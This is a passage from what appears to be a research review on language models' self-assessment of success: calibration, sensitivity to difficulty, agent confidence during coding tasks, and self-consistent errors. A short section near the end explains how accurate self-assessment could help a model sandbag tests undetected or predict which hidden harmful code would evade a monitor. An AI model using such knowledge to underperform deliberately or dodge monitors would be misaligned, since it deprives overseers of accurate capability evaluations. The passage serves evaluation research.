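| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.192 | 34.9% |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.092 | 71.0% |
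| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 | 71.5% |

Claude Haiku 3's confidence was almost constant, averaging about 80% whether the guess had to be within one year or within 20. DeepSeek-R1's confidence changed by about 95% of the correct amount. The two models' guesses were almost equally good, so a model's success at the task is a poor guide to how much its confidence responds to difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash also responded well to difficulty, although its confidence was 10 percentage points too high on average.

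DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had probably memorized the life tables, which would have helped them state accurate probabilities. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 achieved a slope of 0.180 with almost no sign of memorization, so a model can do fairly well without it. Restricting the analysis to answers with no evidence of memorization left DeepSeek-R1's slope at 0.053 and raised o3's to 0.412, though these figures rest on only 45 and 36 answers, respectively.

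A more serious limitation is that LifeEval's prompt reveals the difficulty by stating the tolerance. A model can reason that a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to include the correct answer. The difficulty also comes from the task itself, since nobody can predict a stranger's death to within a year. A low slope therefore shows that a model can turn an obvious constraint into a probability, but not that it can notice gaps in its own skill.

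Claude Sonnet 3.7's results on two other tests in the same study illustrate the difference. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, its average confidence was 84% and it got 98% right. On logic questions from the LSAT, the law school equivalent, its average confidence was 81% but it got 42% right. These two results give a hard-easy slope of 0.94, compared with 0.18 on LifeEval. The exams differ in more than difficulty, and the LSAT figures come from only 86 questions, but a good LifeEval result is clearly not evidence of sensitivity in general.

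### Regression to the mean

Michael and colleagues think the likeliest explanation of the hard-easy effect is regression to the mean, which can arise in two ways.

The simpler one is an error in the analysis. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of solving each task and always reports 60%. If a tester calls the tasks it failed "hard" and those it solved "easy", its confidence appears 60 points too high on the hard tasks and 40 points too low on the easy ones. The measured hard-easy slope is 1, although the estimates are perfect. LifeEval avoids this error because the life tables fix the difficulty before the model answers. With ordinary tasks, the tester should use one set of attempts to sort tasks by difficulty and a separate set to measure success.

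The other way is the limited information described earlier, which flattens the slope of even a well-calibrated estimator. Suppose the estimator's information is x = s + e, where the error e is independent of s. If V is the variance of s, E is the variance of e and μ is the average success probability, the best straight-line estimate is

b = μ + [V / (V + E)](x − μ).

The slope of b on s is V/(V + E), so the hard-easy slope is E/(V + E).

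The reversed slope, of success on confidence, again separates this case from confidence that is simply too flat. The table compares three estimators, with V = E wherever there is noise:

| Estimator | Slope of confidence on success | Hard-easy slope | Slope of success on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy information, correctly drawn towards the average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Noisy information, reported as it is | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
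| Exact information, differences halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

A slope above 1 in the last column means that differences in confidence are too small, whatever the amount of noise. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found such slopes in several models, using generated yes-or-no questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy, a slope of about 2.5. The slope was about 1.5 for Llama 3.1 and about 0.5 for people who answered a subset of the questions. Average confidence was also very similar across all five models tested, although their accuracy differed widely.

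On LifeEval, regression to the mean plausibly explains why the reasoning models' confidence still changes less than the true probability. Their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability and an average slope of about 0.83. This implies a slope of success on confidence of roughly 0.94²/0.83, or 1.06, close to the value of 1 expected from an estimator that uses limited information well. Regression to the mean doesn't explain Claude Haiku 3's result. The prompt stated the tolerance, so the model had information about difficulty, and even an estimator without that information should report the average success rate of 53%, not 80%.

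### Asking for the estimate without the answer

Xu and colleagues found that models' confidence changed little with the difficulty of ordinary exam questions, and they found a simple way to make it change more. They tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on nine sets of questions, covering physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and graduate level. In the quiz format, adapted from an experiment on people, a model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right.

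Claude 3 Sonnet's calibration errors imply that its confidence was about 99% in high-school biology and 89% in graduate-level physics, while its accuracy was 88% and 24%. Over the nine sets, its confidence rose by about 0.15 points for each point of accuracy, a hard-easy slope of 0.85. GPT-4o was more responsive, with a slope of 0.49.

Answer-free confidence estimation splits the quiz into two prompts. In the first, the model sees the ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10, without explaining its estimate. In the second, it answers them. The self-assessment is therefore made in advance and covers a group of questions.

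The split reduced the average expected calibration error of all three models:

| Model | One question, answer and confidence together | Quiz of ten | Answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

(The paper credits GPT-4o with a 58.4% reduction relative to the first column, but its results for the nine sets show that this was Claude's. GPT-4o's was 43%.)

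Part of the drop in calibration error came from a general fall in confidence, which helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones. In college biology, where Llama and Claude got about 90% right, both became underconfident, and their calibration error rose to 17.1 points, from 1.4 and 4.2 respectively when they gave answer and confidence together.

For GPT-4o, however, sensitivity also improved. The slope of its confidence on accuracy over the nine sets rose from 0.51 in the quiz to 0.78 without answers, so the hard-easy slope fell from 0.49 to 0.22. The gain was similar when Xu and colleagues shuffled the questions (0.53 to 0.77) or put five in each group (0.52 to 0.73).

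The contrast is even clearer on two sets of 100 open-ended questions. In the quiz format, GPT-4o's average confidence was 78% on both sets, although it got 74% of the first and 36% of the second right. Without answers, its average confidence was 75% on the first set and 25% on the second.

It is unclear why leaving out the answers helps. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing answers may dominate the model's processing, so that it falls back on a standard confidence level. The advantage may not carry over to newer models, since in Kale's comparison of them, described earlier, estimates made after answering were mostly better. Each group of ten questions also covered only one subject and level, so a model could do well by recognizing graduate-level physics without being able to tell which of the ten questions it would get wrong.

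### Personas that change confidence but not accuracy

The same models also failed on invariance. Xu and colleagues had them play people of different races, genders and ages, both when answering questions and when estimating how many they could answer. The models' accuracy stayed about the same, but their confidence changed. Llama and Claude gave lower estimates when playing women than when playing men, and when playing people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than when playing people in between. GPT-4o's estimates varied little.

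These estimates came from the answer-free method, so a method can reduce calibration error without making confidence invariant. The results aren't a complete test of invariance, because accuracy can change on individual questions while the average stays similar. A model might also treat the role as an instruction to imitate how confident such a person would be. Either way, a company that gives its assistant a persona could change the assistant's reported confidence without changing its ability.

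Xu and colleagues also found that confidence was higher for an "expert" than for a "layman", while accuracy was similar. This result is easy to misread as evidence of the same failure. To measure accuracy, they told the model that it was an expert or a layman, but to measure confidence, they described another person, "A", and asked how many questions A could answer. A low estimate for a layman is therefore reasonable. A proper test would assign the role to the model in both prompts and ask for its confidence in its own answers.

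### Small edits that change the solution

Questions from different subjects or school levels differ in vocabulary, length and format as well as difficulty, and a system's confidence might depend on any of these. Pairs of nearly identical problems remove most such cues. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) created such pairs from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of US high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students edited each problem in two ways, changing as little text as possible. The original method still works after the simple edit, but the hard edit makes a more advanced method necessary. Both edits change the correct answer.

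One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 groups of three, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the wrong solutions, it treated the new condition as the old one and got 1/12.

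The hard edits lowered accuracy in all 18 models tested, while the simple edits mostly had small effects:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Huang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so a tester would have to collect the self-assessments, preferably in advance and in separate prompts. The main comparison should be between the two edited versions. GPT-4o's accuracy was 22.6 points lower after the hard edits than after the simple ones, so its average confidence should be lower by the same amount. Even with one attempt per version, the margin of error on this target across the 279 pairs is about 8 points either way. Judging a single pair takes many more attempts, but the average is enough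 to detect an estimator whose confidence barely changes with difficulty.

The original problems are a poor baseline because models may have memorized them. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32% of the originals from MATH's training portion but only 7% of their simple edits. Comparing the two edited versions also exposes an estimator that lowers its confidence whenever a familiar problem looks slightly different, since it would lower its confidence for both. An estimator that relies on topic or general wording would also rate them about equally. A text-similarity search using either edited version almost always found the original.

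Some cues remain, because annotators often made problems harder by raising the degree of a polynomial or using much larger numbers. An estimator could react to these cues without recognizing that the old method fails. The tester should therefore add control edits that enlarge numbers without affecting the success rate, and hard edits that leave the numbers unchanged. Including edits that make a problem easier also helps, because an estimator that lowers its confidence after every edit will get those wrong.

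Annotators judged which version is "simple" and which is "hard", so the tester has to check those labels against the tested model's success rate. A strong recent model may solve both versions every time. Its confidence should then be equally high on both, and the pair tests invariance instead of sensitivity. To test this model's sensitivity, the tester needs to edit problems that are harder to begin with.

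Edits that leave the solution unchanged can still make a problem harder. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added a short irrelevant passage to each of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems without changing the answer or the method. Accuracy across 38 models fell by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%. A tester who used such passages as a neutral control would therefore be wrong to expect confidence to stay the same.

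In separate prompts, Akimitsu had the models rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. With the passage added, the models rated the problems 0.18 points easier on average. This difference could be chance (p = 0.071), but accurate ratings would have shown an increase in difficulty. Even without the passages, ratings had a correlation of only −0.19 with the models' own accuracy. Accuracy was about 67% in each of the two quarters of problems that the models rated easiest, 59% in the third and 38% in the quarter they rated hardest. The models were rating the problem's difficulty, not their own chance of success, so a direct test would ask for that probability with and without the passage.

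## Testing self-assessment before and during longer tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running a command and reading the result before choosing the next one. Its chance of success changes as it works, so an estimate at any step should give the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given the history so far. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, writes this as P(Y = 1 | h<sub>t</sub>), where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and h<sub>t</sub> is the history up to step t.

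Testers can check estimates against this target by averaging them across attempts at each stage. If the estimates are correct, the average matches the agent's success rate at every stage, just as it does before and after a single answer. If the average drifts away from that rate as turns pass, the estimates are wrong. The average has to include attempts that have already ended, at their final estimates, because otherwise it can change just because those attempts drop out.

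### Predictions for 1,140 coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments. The first used the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench. Each model was shown a task and estimated, as a percentage, its chance of solving the task in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would have very bad consequences. The model wrote the code in response to a separate prompt.

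Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but the other two families showed no trend. Most models tended to give somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they solved than to those they failed (AUROC above 0.5). AUROC improved with general capability only among the Claude models, and most of those still scored below several Llama and GPT models. General capability was therefore a poor predictor of how well a model could anticipate its own failures.

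### Nine contracts

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure and make better decisions as a result. A model received nine coding contracts in sequence. For each one, it estimated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1 and declining cost nothing. Earlier contracts, solutions and results stayed in the prompt, but a contract's result was included only if the model had accepted it.

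Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They used each of the 512 possible orders of feasible and infeasible tasks once, so every contract had a 50% chance of being feasible, whatever had come before.

If a model accepts a share a of the feasible tasks and a share b of the infeasible ones, its expected profit per contract is

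½a − ½b.

| Policy | Feasible accepted | Infeasible accepted | All accepted | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Accept half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Accept half, with some discrimination | 65% | 35% | 50% | $0.15 |
| Accept only feasible tasks | 100% | 0% | 50% | $0.50 |

GPT-4.1's AUROC rose slightly over the nine contracts, but the model kept accepting nearly as many as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in AUROC. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%.

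### More caution or better discrimination?

Accepting fewer contracts at random earns nothing, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have had some ability to recognize feasible tasks. But it could have had that ability from the start. Suppose a model estimates a 95% chance of success on 65% of the feasible tasks and 35% of the infeasible ones, and an 80% chance on all the rest. Its AUROC is 0.65. If it accepts every task it rates above 50%, it accepts every contract and earns nothing. If all its estimates fall by 40 points, it accepts only the tasks it used to rate 95% and earns $0.15 per contract. Its AUROC is still 0.65, so it has become more cautious without getting better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones.

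GPT-4.1's simulated earnings depended on the threshold for accepting a contract. The companion post *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025) simulated contracts from the model's estimates on BigCodeBench, again with half of the tasks feasible. When the estimates were taken at face value, the model accepted every contract and earned nothing. With the most profitable threshold, it earned about $0.10 per contract, which means it accepted feasible tasks only about 20 percentage points more often than infeasible ones.

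The 50% design also prevents a model from increasing its profit by declining contracts at random. If only 20% of contracts were feasible, a model with no knowledge of its abilities would lose $0.60 per contract offered by accepting everything, but only $0.30 by accepting half at random. To tell whether a model has become more cautious or better at recognizing feasible contracts, a tester can find the most profitable acceptance threshold for the first contract and again for the last. If the best achievable profit is the same, the model has only changed how readily it accepts.

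The models' decisions mostly followed a threshold on their stated estimates, but that threshold was above 50%. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. For a model that accepts only when its estimate is above 80%, losing a dollar would matter four times as much as gaining one, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. The stated estimates may instead be inflated, with the decisions reflecting a more accurate estimate. A model that states 80% but decides as if its chance were 50% would behave the same way, so recording decisions as well as percentages is useful.

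### Estimates after every step

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, one of which they could not run. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per issue, and estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting their solution.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The average for each step included finished attempts, so a rise in average confidence from a level that was already too high can't be a correct response to evidence. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because their confidence grew quickly on issues they went on to solve. It later fell below its starting level as their confidence also gradually rose on issues they would fail. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after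 submission than after the first call. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

Asking after every call makes the confidence question part of the task, and earlier estimates may influence later ones. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, avoided this by having a second agent, built on the same model, read the record of the work and give the estimate. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, and asked at three points during each attempt:

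| Model | Success rate | Average estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Here the estimates fell over time by similar amounts whether the attempt was going to succeed or fail. Claude's fell by an average of 46 points for successes and 38 for failures, although accurate estimates should fall more for failures. GPT's expected calibration error improved from 0.32 to 0.19 while its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so its estimates became better calibrated but no better at distinguishing successes from failures. Gemini's AUROC improved, but that result is uncertain because Gemini succeeded only 22 times.

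Claude models' estimates rose in one study and fell in the other. The studies differed in models, tasks and point of view. An agent describing its own progress may sound increasingly sure, while a reviewer reading unfinished work sees that the solution is still missing. Whatever the cause, much of the change in the estimates in both studies had little to do with the eventual outcome.

### Newer agents before and after the work

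Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates before the work began, when the second agent could read the code but not run it, and after it had ended. They tried two prompts for the later estimate, an ordinary review and an instruction to look for bugs. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points, followed by AUROC:

| Model | Before | After, ordinary review | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
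| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35, 0.62 | 39, 0.58 | 26, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77, 0.53 | 55, 0.51 | 40, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 0.64 | 34, 0.55 | 20, 0.64 |

Seeing the finished work did not clearly help. In all three models, AUROC was lower after an ordinary review than before the work, although each difference was within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer.

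Prompting the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all of them, and the researchers checked whether this was more than general caution. GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount on successes (11 points) as on failures (12 points), and fitting its ordinary estimates to the recorded outcomes gave far better calibration than the new prompt did. The other two models' estimates fell more on failures than on successes, by 18 points compared with 5 for Gemini and 16 compared with 8 for Claude. This would mean the prompt made them better at telling successes from failures, but neither difference was statistically significant.

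Overconfidence also persists in agents that use a command line. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their success in advance, then measured it over 32 attempts per task. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large open model GLM-5.2 was 13 points too confident, and two models with 9 billion parameters, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, were 22 and 38 points too confident. On the harder benchmark, the three models were 15, 24 and 41 points too confident. Their estimates fell between the two benchmarks by at least 80% as much as their actual success did, so they did respond to overall difficulty.

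The models' predictions were much less informative about single tasks. Their Brier scores on the easier benchmark, where lower is better, ranged from 0.21 for GLM-5.2 to 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Always predicting a model's own success rate would score about 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and at most 0.25 for the other two models, so none of the three did better than this constant prediction. On one task from the harder benchmark, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

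Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on command-line tasks. On the harder benchmark, its success rate was about 10 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its average estimate was about 7 points lower. This made it less overconfident, which is welcome, but its estimates did not follow the improvement in its ability.

Results are more encouraging for web research, at least at the end of the task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models, including Kimi K2.6, state their confidence at each step while answering difficult questions. At the final step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of four measures based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. Completed research may be easier to judge than completed code because the agent can often see whether it has found a page that confirms its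 answer, whereas a patch can look right and still fail hidden tests.

The weak early estimates may be partly unavoidable, because an agent's confidence in a search it later abandons is a poor guide to whether its final answer will be correct. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches, 87% of attempts contained at least one explicit change of direction, and the average was 8.5 changes. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in every setting before the last change, and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

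AUROC alone can't show whether the agent missed available evidence or the outcome was still open. To find out, a tester can save the state of each attempt at its midpoint, restart the agent from there many times and count the successes. If most saved states lead to success about half the time, no estimator could predict the outcomes much better at that stage. If some states nearly always lead to success and others nearly always lead to failure, an agent that gives them all about the same estimate isn't sensitive enough to the evidence.

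These 2026 measurements mostly repeat the earlier pattern of overconfidence and weak discrimination. The main exception is final estimates in web research. None of the measurements included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the results may not hold for the strongest current agents.

### Evidence or the number of turns

The number of steps an agent has taken can help predict whether it will succeed. If an agent keeps trying until it runs out of steps, its failed attempts will be longer than its successful ones. In Hathidara's tests on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a Qwen2.5-7B agent succeeded in 20% of attempts, but only 6% of all steps came from successful attempts. A score based only on the number of steps, falling with each one, had an AUROC at least as high as the agent's stated confidence, even after the agent was trained to predict the outcome. Within the first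 three steps, that score did no better than chance.

An agent can therefore raise its AUROC by counting turns when all steps are pooled. Hathidara separates three reasons why one estimate might correctly exceed another: the task is easier, the attempt is going better, or the attempt is nearer its end. Comparing attempts at the same task and step number isolates the second reason. Over the first three steps, the untrained agent had an AUROC of 0.83 for ranking tasks but only 0.61 for ranking attempts at the same task, so most of its apparent ability to predict success came from recognizing which tasks it could do.

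To test invariance directly, the tester can insert a dummy turn, as in the impossible-task experiment, as long as the turn doesn't use up the agent's budget.

### Re-asking, agreement and contradiction

Conversations raise the same problem, because a user's follow-up may or may not contain evidence. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked small open models short factual questions and then sent one of several follow-ups. For Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, the changes in percentage points were:

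| Follow-up | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token confidence | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −2.5 | −10 | +14 | +15 | +1 |
| Agrees with the answer | −3 | −10 | +14 | +15 | 0 |
| Contradicts it with a wrong answer | −15 | −17 | +2 | −3 | −26 |
| Contradicts it with the correct answer | +25 | −15 | +9 | +17 | 0 |

An ideal measure would change by the same amount as accuracy. Stated confidence fell after every message, even when the user supplied the correct answer and accuracy rose by 25 points. P(True) barely changed when the user asked again or agreed, as it should, and it fell when a wrong answer misled the model. But it didn't reflect the improvement when the user gave the correct answer. Token confidence and the probe rose when the user merely asked again.

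Tran trained the probe to recognize correct first answers and then left it unchanged. Among answers that were wrong both before and after re-asking, the probe's reading rose by 38 points, or 32 on questions not used to train it. The probe seems to have tracked whether the model kept its answer rather than whether the answer was correct. That result held on questions outside the training set for only two of six models.

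The pattern in stated confidence also varied by model. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four messages. The measures disagreed with each other in other models too, so a test of one measure is poor evidence about another.

An objection without evidence can also change a model's ability. When the user said only that the answer seemed wrong, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned so many correct answers that its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. Its stated confidence fell by 16 points, about half as much as it should have.

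### Benefits and risks of accurate self-assessment

Better estimates of its own abilities help a system decline work it would do badly, but they also help someone misusing it choose attempts that are likely to succeed. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, where a failed action can lead to detection.

The size of this effect depends mostly on discrimination, meaning how well the system distinguishes tasks it can do from tasks it can't. Suppose a system can succeed at 10% of the available tasks. If it attempts 65% of the feasible tasks and 35% of the others, 17% of its attempts will succeed. If it attempts 90% of the feasible tasks and 10% of the others, half will succeed. This improvement helps a company using the system to repair software, but it also helps an attacker using it for break-ins. Overconfidence offers little protection, because an attacker with a record of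 past results can raise the confidence threshold for attempting a task, as in the GPT-4.1 example.

Accurate estimates would also help a model sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. Suppose a model expects to get 90% of the questions right but can get only 60%. If it aims for a score of 45% by spoiling half of its answers at random, it will score 30%. Barkan and colleagues expect such undershooting to be large enough to detect in the models they tested, but better calibration would remove this sign of sandbagging.

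These results don't measure risk, since writing an ordinary Python function is quite different from evading a monitor. Barkan and colleagues propose collecting estimates in advance on tasks where models try to hide harmful behavior in code, which would show how reliably a model can predict which attempts would go unnoticed.

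## Finding out which signal a self-assessment follows

Many signals correlate with a system's chance of success. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, do better on questions about famous people, and fail more often when its answers vary from one attempt to the next. A self-assessment that follows topic, familiarity or variability can score well on tests where that signal predicts success, but fail on tasks where it doesn't. To predict where a self-assessment will go wrong, a tester has to find out which signal it follows.

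### Signals in the question

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) separates information about the question, which any reader could use, from information about the model, such as whether it has learned the fact. The paper identifies several shortcuts that rely only on the question in popular sets of factual questions. In one set, Llama-3-8B's success rate was close to 0% or 100% in many subject areas, so a predictor of its errors could do well by recognizing the subject. Question type is another shortcut, because random guessing gets half of all two-choice questions right and almost no open ones. Faulty answer keys can also help a predictor. If the key accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as errors, and the predictor learns to expect errors on questions of that kind.

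To estimate how much a predictor owes to the model's own knowledge, they subtract the score that the question alone makes possible:

model-side contribution ≈ score with all information − score with question information only.

Suppose a probe on the model's activations has an AUROC of 0.85, and a classifier given only the question reaches 0.78. The difference attributable to knowledge of the model itself is only 0.07. This estimate is rough because the subtraction attributes everything the two sources have in common to the question.

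A self-assessment can reasonably use the topic, since a system that is weak in history should report lower confidence on history questions. But the topic can't show which history questions the system will get right, and a learned link between topics and success doesn't help with a topic that was missing from the training data.

### Training ten models to predict their accuracy

Output consistency is harder to rule out, because it does come from the model. It measures how consistently a model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly, whether or not that answer is right. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy and found that many of the predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy.

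They used academic questions (MMLU-Pro) and arithmetic, each with either four or ten options, and medical exam questions (MedMCQA) with four. The models chose an option without writing out any working, so the researchers could read the probability p<sub>j</sub> of each option j directly. They define accuracy on a question as the probability of the correct option. Output consistency is

C = 1 − H(p) / log M, where H(p) = −Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub> log p<sub>j</sub>

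and M is the number of options. C is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always picks the same option.

Before training, the models stated their chance of answering each question correctly, and these percentages had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. Yax and colleagues then added a linear probe to each model and trained it, along with a small set of extra weights, to predict the original model's accuracy before it answered. The correlation rose to 0.73 on question categories kept out of training. Some of this gain may come from using a probe instead of a written percentage, rather than from the training itself.

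The held-out categories differed in how close they were to the training data. The medical probes learned from 18 subjects, such as surgery and pharmacology, and faced new ones such as ophthalmology. The arithmetic probes faced multiplication by one-digit numbers after training on one-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, which are much closer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations with trained confidence were:

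| Four-option test | With accuracy | With output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The other models mostly showed the same pattern. On average, the correlation with consistency was 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy on the academic and medical questions, and 0.27 lower on arithmetic. Models trained on arithmetic switched to following consistency on academic or medical questions. Models trained on academic or medical questions followed consistency on all of the questions, including arithmetic, so the arithmetic result depends on training on similar questions.

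Yax and colleagues also measured how far each test question was from the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the closer the estimate tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy (r = 0.49).

The models' self-assessments came to follow consistency early in training. For academic and medical questions, they later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the held-out subjects. The models seem to have learned which particular questions they get right, and this knowledge extended only to very similar ones.

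The probe might have picked up consistency because it sat at the end of the network, where the model computes the option probabilities. To check, the researchers moved it to the middle and retrained everything. In the same medical test, the estimates still followed consistency more closely than accuracy (0.88 against 0.76). On arithmetic, where they had followed accuracy more closely, the difference almost disappeared.

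Following consistency can be the best use of limited information. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 95% and splits the rest evenly among the other three, and an estimator can see this but can't tell whether the favored option is right. If it is right on 80% of such questions, the best estimate for all of them is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.017 ≈ 0.76.

This estimate is correct on average, but 19 points too low on the questions the model can answer and 75 points too high on the others. Such estimates also can't fall below chance as long as the favored option is right more often than a random one. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's trained estimates never fell below 25%, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

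### The same wrong answer 95% of the time

The formula for C gives the same value whether the favored option is right or wrong:

| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the other three | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7%, 1.7%, 1.7% | 95% | 0.82 |
| 1.7% | 95%, 1.7%, 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 50%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 |

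An estimator that reports C as its confidence gives 82% in each of the first two cases. Now suppose a tester rewords the question in the second row, and the model still gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. Neither the success probability nor the estimate has changed, so the estimator passes the invariance test even though its estimate is 80 points too high.

A test of ordinary discrimination may not reveal the problem either. On a set of 100 questions, with 60 like the first row, 20 like the second and 20 like the third, the model will make about 33 errors. If software withholds every answer rated below 70%, it removes the 20 evenly split questions and their 10 errors, so the filter looks useful. But nearly 20 of the roughly 23 remaining errors come from questions the model consistently gets wrong.

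Such errors are common enough to matter. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 further answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer as the models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. These models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

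Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two question sets:

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among sampled answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
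| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The first method fails partly because the errors were selected to show no variation, while correct answers could vary. The drop in the other methods is more informative.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors from its internal signals, because a firm false belief can produce the same signal as a firm true one. The probes are evidence against the strongest form of this view, since they beat chance even on a question set they weren't trained on. However, they read the activations after the model had answered, and half of their training examples were self-consistent errors, a far larger share than in ordinary training data.

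A second model helps because it tends to make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

### Confidence in the committed answer

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on the mere fact that it gave that answer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that produce high confidence ratings for wrong answers. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it in the conversation with the correct one and measured the effect on the rating.

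To get a finer measure than the written rating, the researchers used logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. They took the average logit of six high ratings, from 70 to 99, and subtracted the average logit of six low ones, from 0 to 30. They then traced which connections in the network produced the preference for high ratings. Removing fewer than 0.6% of all connections, concentrated in the middle and later layers, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference.

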